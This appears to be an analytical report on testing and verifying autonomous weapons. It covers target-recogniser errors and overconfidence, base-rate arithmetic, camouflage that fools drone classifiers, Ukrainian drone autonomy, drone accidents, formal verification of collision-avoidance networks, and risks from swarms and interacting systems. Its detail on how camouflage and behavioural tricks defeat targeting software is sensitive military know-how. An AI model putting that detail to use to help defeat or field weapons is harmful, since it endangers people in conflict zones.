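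Testers can break the link between vehicle and ground by photographing tanks on tarmac and trucks in mud. But they first have to suspect that the system is using the ground as a cue, and the tank and truck pictures may also differ in dust, shadows, spacing between vehicles or time of day. Another 10,000 pictures from the same training ground would only reinforce the error.

Finding the cause of a failure is also slow, because the fault could be in any of several components. Tate and Sparrow consider a system that sometimes fails to warn its human teammates of a certain threat. The sensor may not have picked up the threat, the recogniser may have misidentified it, or a later stage may have rated it unimportant or withheld the warning. Even if the recogniser is at fault, engineers must still find out whether the problem is in the algorithm, the training data or an ordinary programming bug.

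### Misplaced confidence

Many recognisers attach a confidence figure to each identification. The figure is well calibrated if identifications made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. In the Air Force experiment, Simpson said, the algorithm's confidence was 90% while its accuracy was about 25%. A rule that sent identifications below 80% confidence to a human analyst would not have caught errors made at 90% confidence.

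The way a typical network calculates confidence helps to explain this. It computes a score for each category it knows, raises the number e to the power of each score, and divides each result by the total. If a picture scores 4.0 for "tank" and 1.8 for "truck", the confidence in "tank" is

e^4.0 / (e^4.0 + e^1.8) = 54.6 / 60.6 = 0.90.

The percentages have to add up to 100 across a network's categories, so one that has only "tank" and "truck" must classify a combine harvester as one or the other. A confidence of 90% means that the score for "tank" is well above the score for "truck", but the picture may still resemble nothing in the training data.

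Developers can reduce overconfidence by dividing all the scores by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of test pictures. Dividing by 2 would lower the 90% to 75%. But the constant suits those pictures, and a new sensor angle may need a different one. The division also does not change which category scores highest, so with two categories the confidence in the chosen one stays above 50%, even if the recogniser is wrong three times in four.

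Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm, and did not think the Air Force should give up on automated target recognition. That is a reasonable interpretation of one experiment, but an operator using the system would still have no warning that its training data were wrong.

### When targets are rare

Alarms can become much less trustworthy even if the recogniser works exactly as it did in testing. Suppose it finds 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones. If a share m of the vehicles in an area is military, the share of alarms that are right is

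0.95m / (0.95m + 0.01(1 − m)).

| Military vehicles per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 5 | 99% |
| 100 | 95 | 9 | 91% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 9.99 | 9% |

On a test range with equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, 99% of the vehicles that a munition flags as military are military. On a road where only 10 vehicles in 1,000 are military, the same munition is slightly more likely to hit a civilian vehicle than a military one if it attacks the first vehicle it flags. The software and the appearance of both kinds of vehicle are the same in both places, but military vehicles make up a much smaller share of the traffic on the road.

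To bring the share of correct alarms back to 99% on that road, the makers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that they had done so, they would have to test the system on 29,956 civilian vehicles without a single false alarm. A commander may find it easier to change the mix of vehicles the system encounters, by attacking only where reconnaissance has found a military column or where civilians cannot drive.

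A distribution shift makes the problem worse. If dusk lowers the detection rate to 70% and raises the false alarm rate to 5%, the same road produces 7 correct alarms and 49.5 false ones, so only 12% are correct. Current operations do involve mixed traffic. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported in June 2026 that Ukraine's midrange drones were destroying trucks on roads that civilian and military vehicles share.

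### Camouflage and deception

Tests based on random samples can poorly predict how a system will perform against an enemy, because the enemy does not choose its methods at random. Suppose that only 1 in 1,000 possible combinations of paint, netting and decoys prevents the system from recognising a truck. In random trials, the system will fail about once in every 1,000 attempts. If the enemy finds one of those combinations and applies it to every truck, the system may fail nearly every time.

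Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes an older trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, as one of its officials remembered it. Engineers spent six days improving a robot's ability to detect people while marines walked around it. On the seventh day, eight marines tried to reach the robot undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight. A robot able to detect half of such approaches would miss eight in a row only once in 256 trials. The marines had no technical knowledge of the software, but they avoided looking like people walking, which was what it had learned to detect.

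A current example comes from Russian-held Ukraine. Since late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers have posted pictures of military trucks there painted with bold zebra stripes. One blogger called the paint an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). In UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explained that the stripes are meant to make the trucks look unlike the images in a drone's classifier's training data. He expected any one pattern to have a "brief shelf life", because developers could retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles.

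The photographs show that Russian units are painting trucks, but not how many drones have missed as a result. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) thought the number would depend on the quality of the drones' sensors and algorithms, and on whether they carry thermal cameras. Paint may do little to hide a hot engine. High-contrast stripes may also make a truck easier for a human pilot to spot, so the tactic makes most sense against drones that rely heavily on software.

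Ukraine's defence ministry says its software can tell real equipment from decoys by combining shape, surface texture and heat, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026). This is a sensible defence because an enemy has to fake all three at once. But the ministry has an interest in advertising its drones and gives no error rate. A Ukrainian weapon maker was more guarded, telling Air Force Times that autonomous targeting works in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged". CSIS says that recognition models need a constant supply of new battlefield data to stay accurate as the enemy adapts.

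### Changed missions and continued learning

Armed forces often use equipment for jobs its designers did not plan for. The Department of Defense cites the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed to hit fixed targets such as buildings. When crews needed to hit moving vehicles, they worked out how to do it with the same bomb. Autonomous systems will face similar demands without an operator who can improvise. A surveillance aircraft designed to navigate by GPS in a minor conflict may have to work in a major one where the enemy jams GPS. A ground vehicle tested on American roads may have to drive on the left in Britain.

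Ukraine's security service stopped using the Altius, a loitering munition from the US company Anduril, in 2024, according to razomua.media's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems*. Under Russian jamming, the drones often lost communications and could not strike their targets. Anduril replied that its drones had hit a significant number of Russian targets. Both statements could be true, because a drone may work where jamming is weak and fail where it is strong.

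If a system keeps learning after fielding, routine work could quickly erase most of its original training. In a very simple model, each new experience, such as a patrol, counts for 1% of what the system knows and reduces the weight of everything earlier by 1%. The original training then has a weight of 0.99^n after n experiences, or about 5% after 299 routine patrols, though real networks forget less evenly.

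Continued learning also gives the enemy a way to influence the system. If a ground vehicle has learned to avoid brown surfaces, an enemy who notices could steer it by spreading brown material on the road. Freezing the software prevents this, but someone must then decide when the old training no longer fits. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026), a policy study of the Pentagon's main process for buying software, found that direction on when to retrain and how to manage declining performance was weak or missing.

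### Automated terminal guidance in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine use software to steer drones through the last part of an attack, largely because jamming cuts the radio link to the pilot. In 2024 a Ukrainian official said that manually controlled drones hit their targets 30–50% of the time, down from earlier levels, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. The military news site Trench Art reports that automated guidance came into large-scale use on short-range drones in 2025 and on midrange drones in 2026.

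In its basic form, the software locks on to the image of a target in the drone's camera and keeps steering the drone towards it if the pilot loses contact. Ukraine says that a human must make any decision to strike, according to *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*. The midrange drones do more without an operator. The defence ministry says an operator flies the drone to a designated area, where the onboard computer takes over. The drone then finds its position by comparing roads and rivers with stored satellite pictures, looks for military equipment, puts a marker on a target it recognises and dives. It is unclear from this description whether an operator confirms the target first. If nobody does, the drone meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system.

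CSIS reports that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. This is good evidence that automation can correct one kind of field failure, the loss of the radio link, but much weaker evidence about whether the drones hit the right targets. Suppose that 20 of every 100 drones reach a target under manual control and 70 do with the software, and that 5% of arriving drones strike the wrong object either way. Correct strikes would rise from 19 to 66.5 per 100 launches, and mistaken strikes from 1 to 3.5. A pilot who has lost the link also cannot intervene if the software's lock shifts from a truck to the bus behind it.

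Industry figures quoted in the same news report said that the software often still needs improvement and that its performance depends on battlefield conditions. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) found that drone autonomy still requires significant involvement from pilots. Much of the Ukrainian evidence therefore concerns people and software working together, and the results might not hold if the people were removed.

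### Accidents with drone boats and uncrewed aircraft

Failures in trials have often had more ordinary causes than recognition errors. In April 2025 a US Navy procurement unit announced a successful demonstration of the software that controlled its BlackSea drone boats, and called it a major step forward. Two accidents followed within months, Reuters reported that August. In one, a BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while being towed, and the support boat towing it capsized, throwing its captain into the water. In the other, during a July test off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix the software, another drone boat hit the stalled one, flew over its deck and landed in the water.

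A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved human error and software failures, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Separate tests of the two programs could easily miss such a fault. The Navy and the boats' makers declined to comment, so the explanation rests on one anonymous source.

In another Navy exercise, in May 2025, 30 boats running Anduril's Lattice software rejected their inputs and automatically idled. Crews spent the night towing them to shore, according to a Wall Street Journal extract in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. Four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Stopping is a sensible response to a fault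 when a boat is alone in open water, but a stationary boat is a hazard among moving vessels, as the July collision also showed.

Two of Anduril's Altius drones also crashed during Air Force tests in Florida in November 2025. One fell 8,000 feet and the other spiralled down soon afterwards, according to OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. In Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company objected that critics were building a story out of a small handful of setbacks. The company has a point, because a list of crashes gives no failure rate without the number of flights, and a drone can crash for reasons unrelated to its autonomy. But without flight totals, outsiders also cannot confirm that the setbacks are as rare as the company implies.

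The most expensive recent case is the loss of a YFQ-42A, one of the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are uncrewed fighters meant to fly alongside crewed ones. It crashed shortly after take-off in the California desert on 6 April 2026, injuring nobody. *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), published by its maker, General Atomics, traces the crash to an autopilot error in calculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company's president said the fault lay in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. Such an error can occur even in a familiar environment with no enemy present.

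Flights resumed on 21 May with corrected software. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, argued in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* that the episode supported the decision to take risks in testing instead of in operations. This is a good argument, since a crash on a test flight destroys an aircraft but may prevent a worse loss later. But finding one fault gives little indication of how many remain. The Air Force awarded its first production contracts for these aircraft on 18 June, four weeks after flights resumed (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 for the corrected software in that time would have taken more than ten flawless flights a day.

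*YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that by 1 December the YFQ-42A had fired an air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay at a digital target in secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert. Such a shot tests whether the aircraft can release a missile safely. A digital target behaves only as its programmers intend, so the harder test against an opponent who hides and deceives is still to come.

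### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 the UN panel of experts that monitors sanctions on Libya reported that government-aligned forces had pursued retreating troops with armed drones and with autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2, a small loitering munition from the Turkish company STM. The panel described the autonomous weapons as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". Many accounts of autonomous weapons cite this 2020 episode as the first time a machine hunted people on its own, but the evidence is weaker than those accounts suggest.

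The panel established that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, in breach of the arms embargo. It did not describe a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, or identify anyone killed in one. The sentence about the pursuit also covers remotely piloted drones and other loitering munitions, so it does not show which weapon hit whom. STM's chief executive later said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

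Flying without a data link doesn't show that a drone chose its own target either, since a Ukrainian drone can do that after its pilot has locked it on to a truck. Investigators can identify the model from wreckage but may not be able to tell which mode it flew in. Launch records or the munition's stored data might show this, but nobody has published them. Without them, we can't tell from this episode whether the Kargu-2's recogniser worked as its makers expected, or whether anyone used it at all.

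## What can be proved before a system is used?

Tests only sample a system's behaviour, so the system may still behave unexpectedly in cases nobody tried. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system has a stated property in every case the model covers. Researchers have produced such proofs for small neural networks that advise aircraft when to turn. They have had much more trouble proving properties of whole flights, and nobody knows how to write some of the most important requirements for weapons in a form that could be used in a proof.

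### A proof about a tiny network

Imagine a ground vehicle that slows down when it strays from the middle of a track. Its controller is a neural network with one input, x, the vehicle's distance in metres to the right of the middle (a negative number means left). Two hidden nodes compute

a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x),

and the output, y = a + b, is the number of metres per second by which the vehicle slows. This is the model. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5 while x is between −1 and 1.

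A tester could try a thousand values of x and find no violation, but infinitely many would remain unchecked. A proof can cover a whole range of values at once. If x is between −1 and 1, then a and b are each between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is too loose because it allows a and b to both equal 1, which is impossible. Splitting the range into two cases gives a tighter bound. If x is zero or more, b is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, a is 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. The property therefore holds for every x in the range.

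The proof does not cover a vehicle that is 3 metres off the track, and it does not help if the sensor reports 0.2 metres when the true distance is 3 metres.

### Limits that apply to all programs

Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it will ever send the command to fire. If that command is added as the last step of a program that otherwise never sends it, the altered program will send it exactly when the original finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any program will finish, which Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can do. The theorem does not rule out proving that a particular program has a given property.

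Similar results hold for many hybrid systems, in which software switches a physical process between kinds of motion, such as left and right turns. Even for some quite simple ones, no procedure can decide in every case whether the system will ever reach a given state, such as a collision.

These theorems concern procedures that have to work for every program. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program, as the tracked vehicle shows. They can also write software in a style that makes proof easier, and a checker can still be useful if it sometimes answers "don't know". Networks built from nodes like a and b are easier to check in one respect, because they carry out a fixed number of simple steps and then stop. A procedure can always determine whether their outputs stay within stated limits, but it may take too long to be practical.

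### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu helps uncrewed aircraft avoid collisions. Its developers first stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. Researchers then trained 45 neural networks that could replace the table and fit into 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of an early prototype of these networks.

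Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. The advice is either "clear of conflict" (no turn is needed) or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A strong turn is 3 degrees a second. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks runs.

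Every network has 300 hidden nodes like a and b in the example. Splitting each of them into two cases would produce 2^300 cases, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. The Reluplex program avoids most of this work. It searches for an input that violates the property, temporarily lets nodes take inconsistent values, and repairs them one by one. It splits a node into two cases only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues found that after splitting about a tenth of the nodes, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

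| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time for settled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
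| Intruder straight ahead and moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 3 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

Four more properties, each checked on one network, held. In all, Reluplex proved the property in 130 of 171 combinations of network and property, found violations in 36 and ran out of time on five. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so the 35 violations of the second property turned out to be acceptable and the mistake was in the property. The violation in the last row was a real disagreement between a network and the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

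The formal versions of these properties are much narrower than their descriptions in English. In the third row, "straight ahead" means within 3.4 degrees of the aircraft's nose and between about 460 and 550 metres away, with both aircraft flying at more than 1,050 kilometres an hour. At those speeds they would meet in less than a second, far too late for a turn of 3 degrees a second to help. The networks may well advise a turn earlier, but this property does not prove that they do. Katz and colleagues also note that their program uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so they could not fully guarantee its results.

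### Why checking a network can take so long

The same work includes a proof that checking such networks is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. Here the proposed solution is an input that violates the property, and running the network once is enough to check it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

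To show that network checking is one of them, Katz and colleagues turned a known NP-complete problem into a network. The problem, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A or B or C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute

1 − max(0, 1 − (A + B + C)),

which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. For "not A", it uses 1 − A. If the list has 50 clauses, the network adds up 50 of these results, and the total can reach 50 only if some choice satisfies every clause. A fast method for deciding whether any network's output can reach a given value would therefore solve any 3-SAT problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

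This result describes the worst case, and real networks may be much easier. The deepest chain of splits that Reluplex needed for any ACAS Xu property averaged 69, far short of 300.

### From single decisions to whole flights

A neural network can give sensible advice in every situation checked individually and still lead an aircraft into a collision, because each turn changes the situation the network must respond to next. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) therefore analysed the whole loop of advice, movement and new advice. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows all advice immediately.

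Their method starts from the collisions and works backwards:

1. They define a near-collision as two aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet (about 150 metres) apart.
2. They divide all near-collisions into 1,267,200 groups by position, speeds, heading, previous advice and whether the aircraft were changing height relative to each other.
3. For each group, a program works out where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
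4. It rounds those positions, speeds and headings to a grid, runs the networks on the rounded values, and discards any state in which they would have given different advice.
5. It repeats the last two steps until no earlier states remain, or until it reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 18.5 kilometres apart, outside the system's range. In the second case it has found a flight that starts safely and ends in a near-collision.

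The program usually found such a flight in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the flights with the original networks, without rounding, those networks failed in the same way. In one case, a fast intruder came up from behind a slower aircraft that was already moving out of its path, and the networks turned the slower aircraft back into danger. In another, the advice flipped from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, when the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the number the network received made a huge jump.

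Random simulation rarely found these failures. In batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters at constant relative height, an average of 17 ended in a near-collision. When the relative height was changing, only about seven in 150 million did. The method has its own weakness, because it checks for near-collisions only once a second.

Bak and Tran proved safety under narrower conditions, though only for the version with rounded inputs. One proof holds only if the protected aircraft flies at between about 1,100 and 1,300 kilometres an hour, which is faster than an airliner. At about 1,060 kilometres an hour they found another near-collision. Another proof fixes both speeds, at about 220 kilometres an hour for the protected aircraft and 200 for the intruder. The failures show that dozens of successful proofs about single decisions had not established that the networks would keep aircraft safely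 apart. These were prototype networks, so the failures do not show that any version of ACAS Xu in service is unsafe.

### What the tools can do in 2026

Checking the networks themselves has become far quicker since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest in which three tools settled all 186 questions in the standard ACAS Xu set, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The set includes the property on which Reluplex ran out of time. The best tools calculate bounds and split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose, much as in the vehicle example, but they use graphics processors and much tighter bounds.

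The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found violations of 1,182. Nearly a third of the questions concerned small text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, all of which it settled. Without them its share falls to 91%. Some results show how much the difficulty varies:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
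|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a small model of a quadrotor drone | 275 | The controller is stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice suits the situation | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers (a newer type of image network) | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognisers | 0.9–1.8 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
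| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The outcome depends on the type of network and the size of the disturbance as well as the size of the network. The largest network caused no difficulty, but some of the smallest did. Most of the image properties concern local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular picture do not change its label. For the vision transformers, each colour value could change by 1 part in 255. In another set of questions, an indoor robot's camera could move by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Branches on a tank or zebra stripes on a truck change a picture far more than this, and proofs about a few hundred pictures do not extend to other pictures.

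The tools can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result from the winner and 94 from the tool in fourth place. Incorrect results include violations claimed without a valid example. False proofs are harder to detect, because the organisers can expose one only if another tool finds a violation.

### Requirements that nobody can write down

Some requirements translate easily into mathematics. "Stay 500 metres from this point" becomes

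√(x² + y²) ≥ 500 at all times,

where x and y are the vehicle's distances east and north of the point. If its navigation error never exceeds 30 metres, engineers can prove that the estimated distance stays above 530 metres, and the requirement follows. Jamming may push the error above 30 metres, and then the proof no longer applies, but at least everyone can see which assumption failed.

The rule "do not attack a person who is surrendering" has no agreed definition in terms of sensor data. People surrender by raising their hands, waving a cloth, dropping a weapon or calling out, and the same actions can mean something else. Engineers could train a network to recognise surrender and prove that the weapon never fires when the network detects one. But if the network misses one surrender in ten, the weapon may still attack those people, even if the proof is correct. Following the rule therefore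 still depends on how often the network misses a surrender, which only tests can measure.

The same gap affects much simpler ideas, such as a vehicle 20 metres ahead, because no formula defines the set of all pictures that show one. One set of questions in the competition therefore uses a second network, which takes a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings and generates a picture of a vehicle at that distance. A tool then tries to prove that the first network's estimate is close to the chosen distance for every picture the generator can produce. The winner settled 20 of these 21 questions, eight of them with a proof. But such a proof does not cover vehicles under camouflage netting if the generator never learned to draw them.

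The Department of Defense says that requirements for autonomous systems are often "untestable, or poorly defined", and recommends formal verification as one remedy. Writing a requirement in logic removes ambiguity, and a checker can find contradictions like the one in the robot arm's instructions. The Department claims that formal verification ensures that requirements are complete as well as consistent and unambiguous, but it cannot reveal a requirement that everyone forgot. None of the ten properties that Reluplex checked stated that the aircraft must not collide.

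### Whether narrow proofs are worth the effort

Proofs that cover only the easy parts of a system can still prevent accidents. Suppose the loitering munition goes wrong on 1 mission in 100, and in a fifth of those cases it dives on something outside its search area. A proof that the software never commands a dive outside the area would remove those cases and cut the failure rate from 10 to 8 in 1,000 missions, provided that the navigation error stays within its assumed limit. Trials alone would need 29,956 flights without such a dive to show that it happens less than once in 10,000 missions. The proof would not prevent the other four-fifths of the failures, in which the munition picks the wrong target inside the area.

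Proofs are therefore most useful when the property matters in itself and depends on few assumptions about the outside world. Not crossing a boundary on a map meets both conditions fairly well, and engineers can enforce it with a small separate program that is easier to prove correct than the rest of the software. Proofs about a network's advice are less useful, because the advice matters only through the movements that follow. They can still be a good way to find errors, since a violation comes with an exact input that engineers can replay. Proofs are also easier to redo than trials when the software is updated often. Any change may invalidate a proof, but rerunning an automated check for a few minutes is much less work than repeating thousands of flights.

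Cost is a fair objection to formal verification. The Department of Defense warns that the method requires expensive specialists and tools, can become computationally impractical for very large systems, and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. Much of what an autonomous weapon does involves such interactions.

### DARPA's programmes and AI-written tools

DARPA has funded two programmes that aim at broader guarantees. One of them, Assured Autonomy, sought ways to keep checking systems with learned components throughout their lives, instead of certifying them once. In its advice on testing AI models, the Department of Defense refers testers to the programme's website but describes none of the programme's findings.

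The second programme, AI Quantified, covers more general models. When it launched the programme, DARPA (2024) said it wanted mathematical foundations for assessing generative AI and guaranteeing its performance. The hypothesis, according to DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, is that mathematics combined with better measurement can guarantee what an AI system can do, and when and why it will or will not do it. DARPA objects that current evaluations resemble quizzes for people, even though a model that answers a question correctly may fail when someone rewords it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers ask industry for ways to guarantee the performance and accuracy* reported that methods for such guarantees did not yet exist.

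Progress is hard to judge from the announcements. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that the company won a $3.7 million contract to develop the programme's evaluation framework, so in December 2025 a central part of the work was still to be done. Any guarantee about performance on new inputs will need an assumption about which inputs occur, and an enemy will try to make that assumption false.

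AI systems can now write mathematical proofs that a computer checks line by line. If they could do the same for control software, they would reduce the need for scarce specialists. The competition also offers evidence on whether AI can build the checking tools. Its runner-up, Vibecheck, is a verifier that two researchers created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to Ladner and colleagues, Vibecheck settled 3,108 questions in the main track, including all those on ACAS Xu and the quadrotor, and the organisers found no incorrect results.

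This is impressive, but when Vibecheck reports that a property holds, users have to trust a large piece of AI-written software. If an AI system instead wrote a proof that a small, trusted program could check, users would not need to trust the software that produced it. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that others can check. An armed force could then accept a proof from a tool it did not trust, but people would still have to decide whether the property was the right one to prove.

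## What changes when systems act in groups or run on language models?

Most tests and proofs cover one machine at a time, but armed forces increasingly want machines to work in groups, which may one day face an enemy's groups. Some forces have also begun to adopt language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model, tools and a memory to work towards a goal over many steps. The behaviour of both swarms and agents depends on a long chain of interactions, so good test results for a single drone or a single step are weak evidence of how the whole swarm or agent will behave.

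### Local rules in a swarm

Drones in a typical swarm have no leader. Each drone follows a few rules about its nearest neighbours, such as keeping a safe distance, matching their speed and heading, and staying close to the group. No rule describes the movement of the whole swarm, which results from thousands of small adjustments.

Imagine thirty drones flying in single file at 15 metres a second. Each adjusts its speed to the drone ahead but overcorrects by 10%. If the leader slows by 1 metre a second, the second drone slows by 1.1, the third by 1.21, and the nth by

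1.1^(n − 1).

For the thirtieth drone this comes to 15.9 metres a second, so it has to stop. A tester who flew only two drones would see a discrepancy of 0.1 metres a second and would probably ignore it. If each drone undercorrected by 10% instead, the disturbance would shrink to 0.05 metres a second by the end of the line. A small detail of one rule determines whether the column stays together, and its effect becomes obvious only in a large group.

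Communication delays can also make a group behave unexpectedly. Suppose ten loitering munitions follow the rule "attack the nearest vehicle that no other munition has claimed". If jamming delays their messages by a few seconds, all ten may dive on the same truck. Each munition has followed its rule, so testing any one of them alone would not reveal the problem.

In the best-known American swarm trial, in October 2016, three F/A-18 fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over China Lake, California. The drones had no leader or individual flight plans, and coordinated by exchanging messages. The Pentagon reported that they made decisions collectively, flew in changing formations and adapted as drones joined or left the group. The trial showed that such coordination is possible on a test range, but did not measure how often it fails or whether it works when an enemy tries to disrupt it.

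For group behaviour, a flight of 103 drones also counts as one trial, not 103. Ruling out a group failure rate of 1 in 100 would take 299 flawless flights by the whole swarm, or 30,797 individual drone flights. Simulation is much cheaper, but a small error in how the simulator models the drones' responses to one another could turn the 1.1 in the column example into 0.9.

### Faults shared by every copy

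Suppose an armed force launches 100 munitions, each with a 1% chance of choosing the wrong target. If their failures are independent, an average of one munition fails per mission, and the chance that ten or more fail together is less than one in a million. But all 100 run the same software. If a fault in that software appears only in a certain kind of haze, and haze covers the whole search area on 1 mission in 100, then every munition fails on that mission and none fail on the other 99. The average failure rate is 1% either way, so testers who measure only the average for single munitions cannot distinguish the two cases.

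In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) called the worst version of this "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons turn on their own side because of hacking, a software error or an unexpected interaction with their surroundings. He measured the danger by "damage potential", the harm a system could do before a person can correct a failure. For example, if 20 launchers each attack a wrong target every 30 seconds and their operators need two minutes to notice and stop them, the launchers will make 80 mistaken attacks, compared with four for a single launcher.

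Scharre accepted that better design, testing and training make such failures less likely, but argued that they cannot remove the risk from complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. He concluded that armed forces should weigh how bad a failure could be as well as how often it might happen. This seems right for large groups of identical weapons, though how strongly it applies depends on their range and payload, since a munition that destroys itself on impact can carry out only one mistaken attack.

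### When opposing systems meet

An armed force can test its swarm against a copy of that swarm or a guess at the enemy's. It can't test against the enemy's real system, because the enemy keeps the software secret and may change it the week before the battle. Commanders want to be able to predict how their own systems will behave without anyone else being able to. Scharre observed that competitors are unlikely to share their algorithms, since doing so would invite "behavioral hacking", his term for exploiting a system's predictable reactions.

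Two sets of rules that look moderate in separate tests can escalate a conflict when they interact. Suppose Blue's patrol boats answer any hostile act with a response one level higher on a scale from 1 (following) to 10 (opening fire). In tests, a target boat makes a single level-1 move and the Blue boat replies at level 2, which looks proportionate. If Red's boats follow the same rule, the first level-1 move leads to gunfire after nine replies, which takes 18 seconds at two seconds a reply.

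Blue's engineers could discover this loop by testing two Blue boats against each other, but they would miss one that depended on a Red rule they had never imagined. Testing against many invented opponents helps, and testing against captured equipment helps more, but neither can fully predict what will happen when two current systems first meet.

### The 2010 flash crash

Stock markets offer the closest civilian example of competing algorithms that nobody had tested together. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. According to Scharre's account of the official report, an automated program completed a large sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours. High-frequency trading programs reacted to the sale and to one another, and prices fell rapidly. Scharre argued that autonomous weapons could interact in a similar way,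 too fast for people to intervene. An article in Foreign Policy (2018) called the result a "flash war".

The cause of the crash is disputed. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and an official at the futures regulator said the trader's conduct was "at least significantly responsible" for one of the conditions behind the crash. Independent researchers found that several causes had combined. Scharre concluded that automated trading had at least made the crash worse, but not that it had caused it.

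The analogy also exaggerates the military danger in one respect. Trading programs act in fractions of a second and can repeat a trade thousands of times, whereas a drone boat has to cross water and a launcher runs out of missiles. The analogy therefore fits missile defence, electronic warfare and cyber operations better than it fits ground vehicles.

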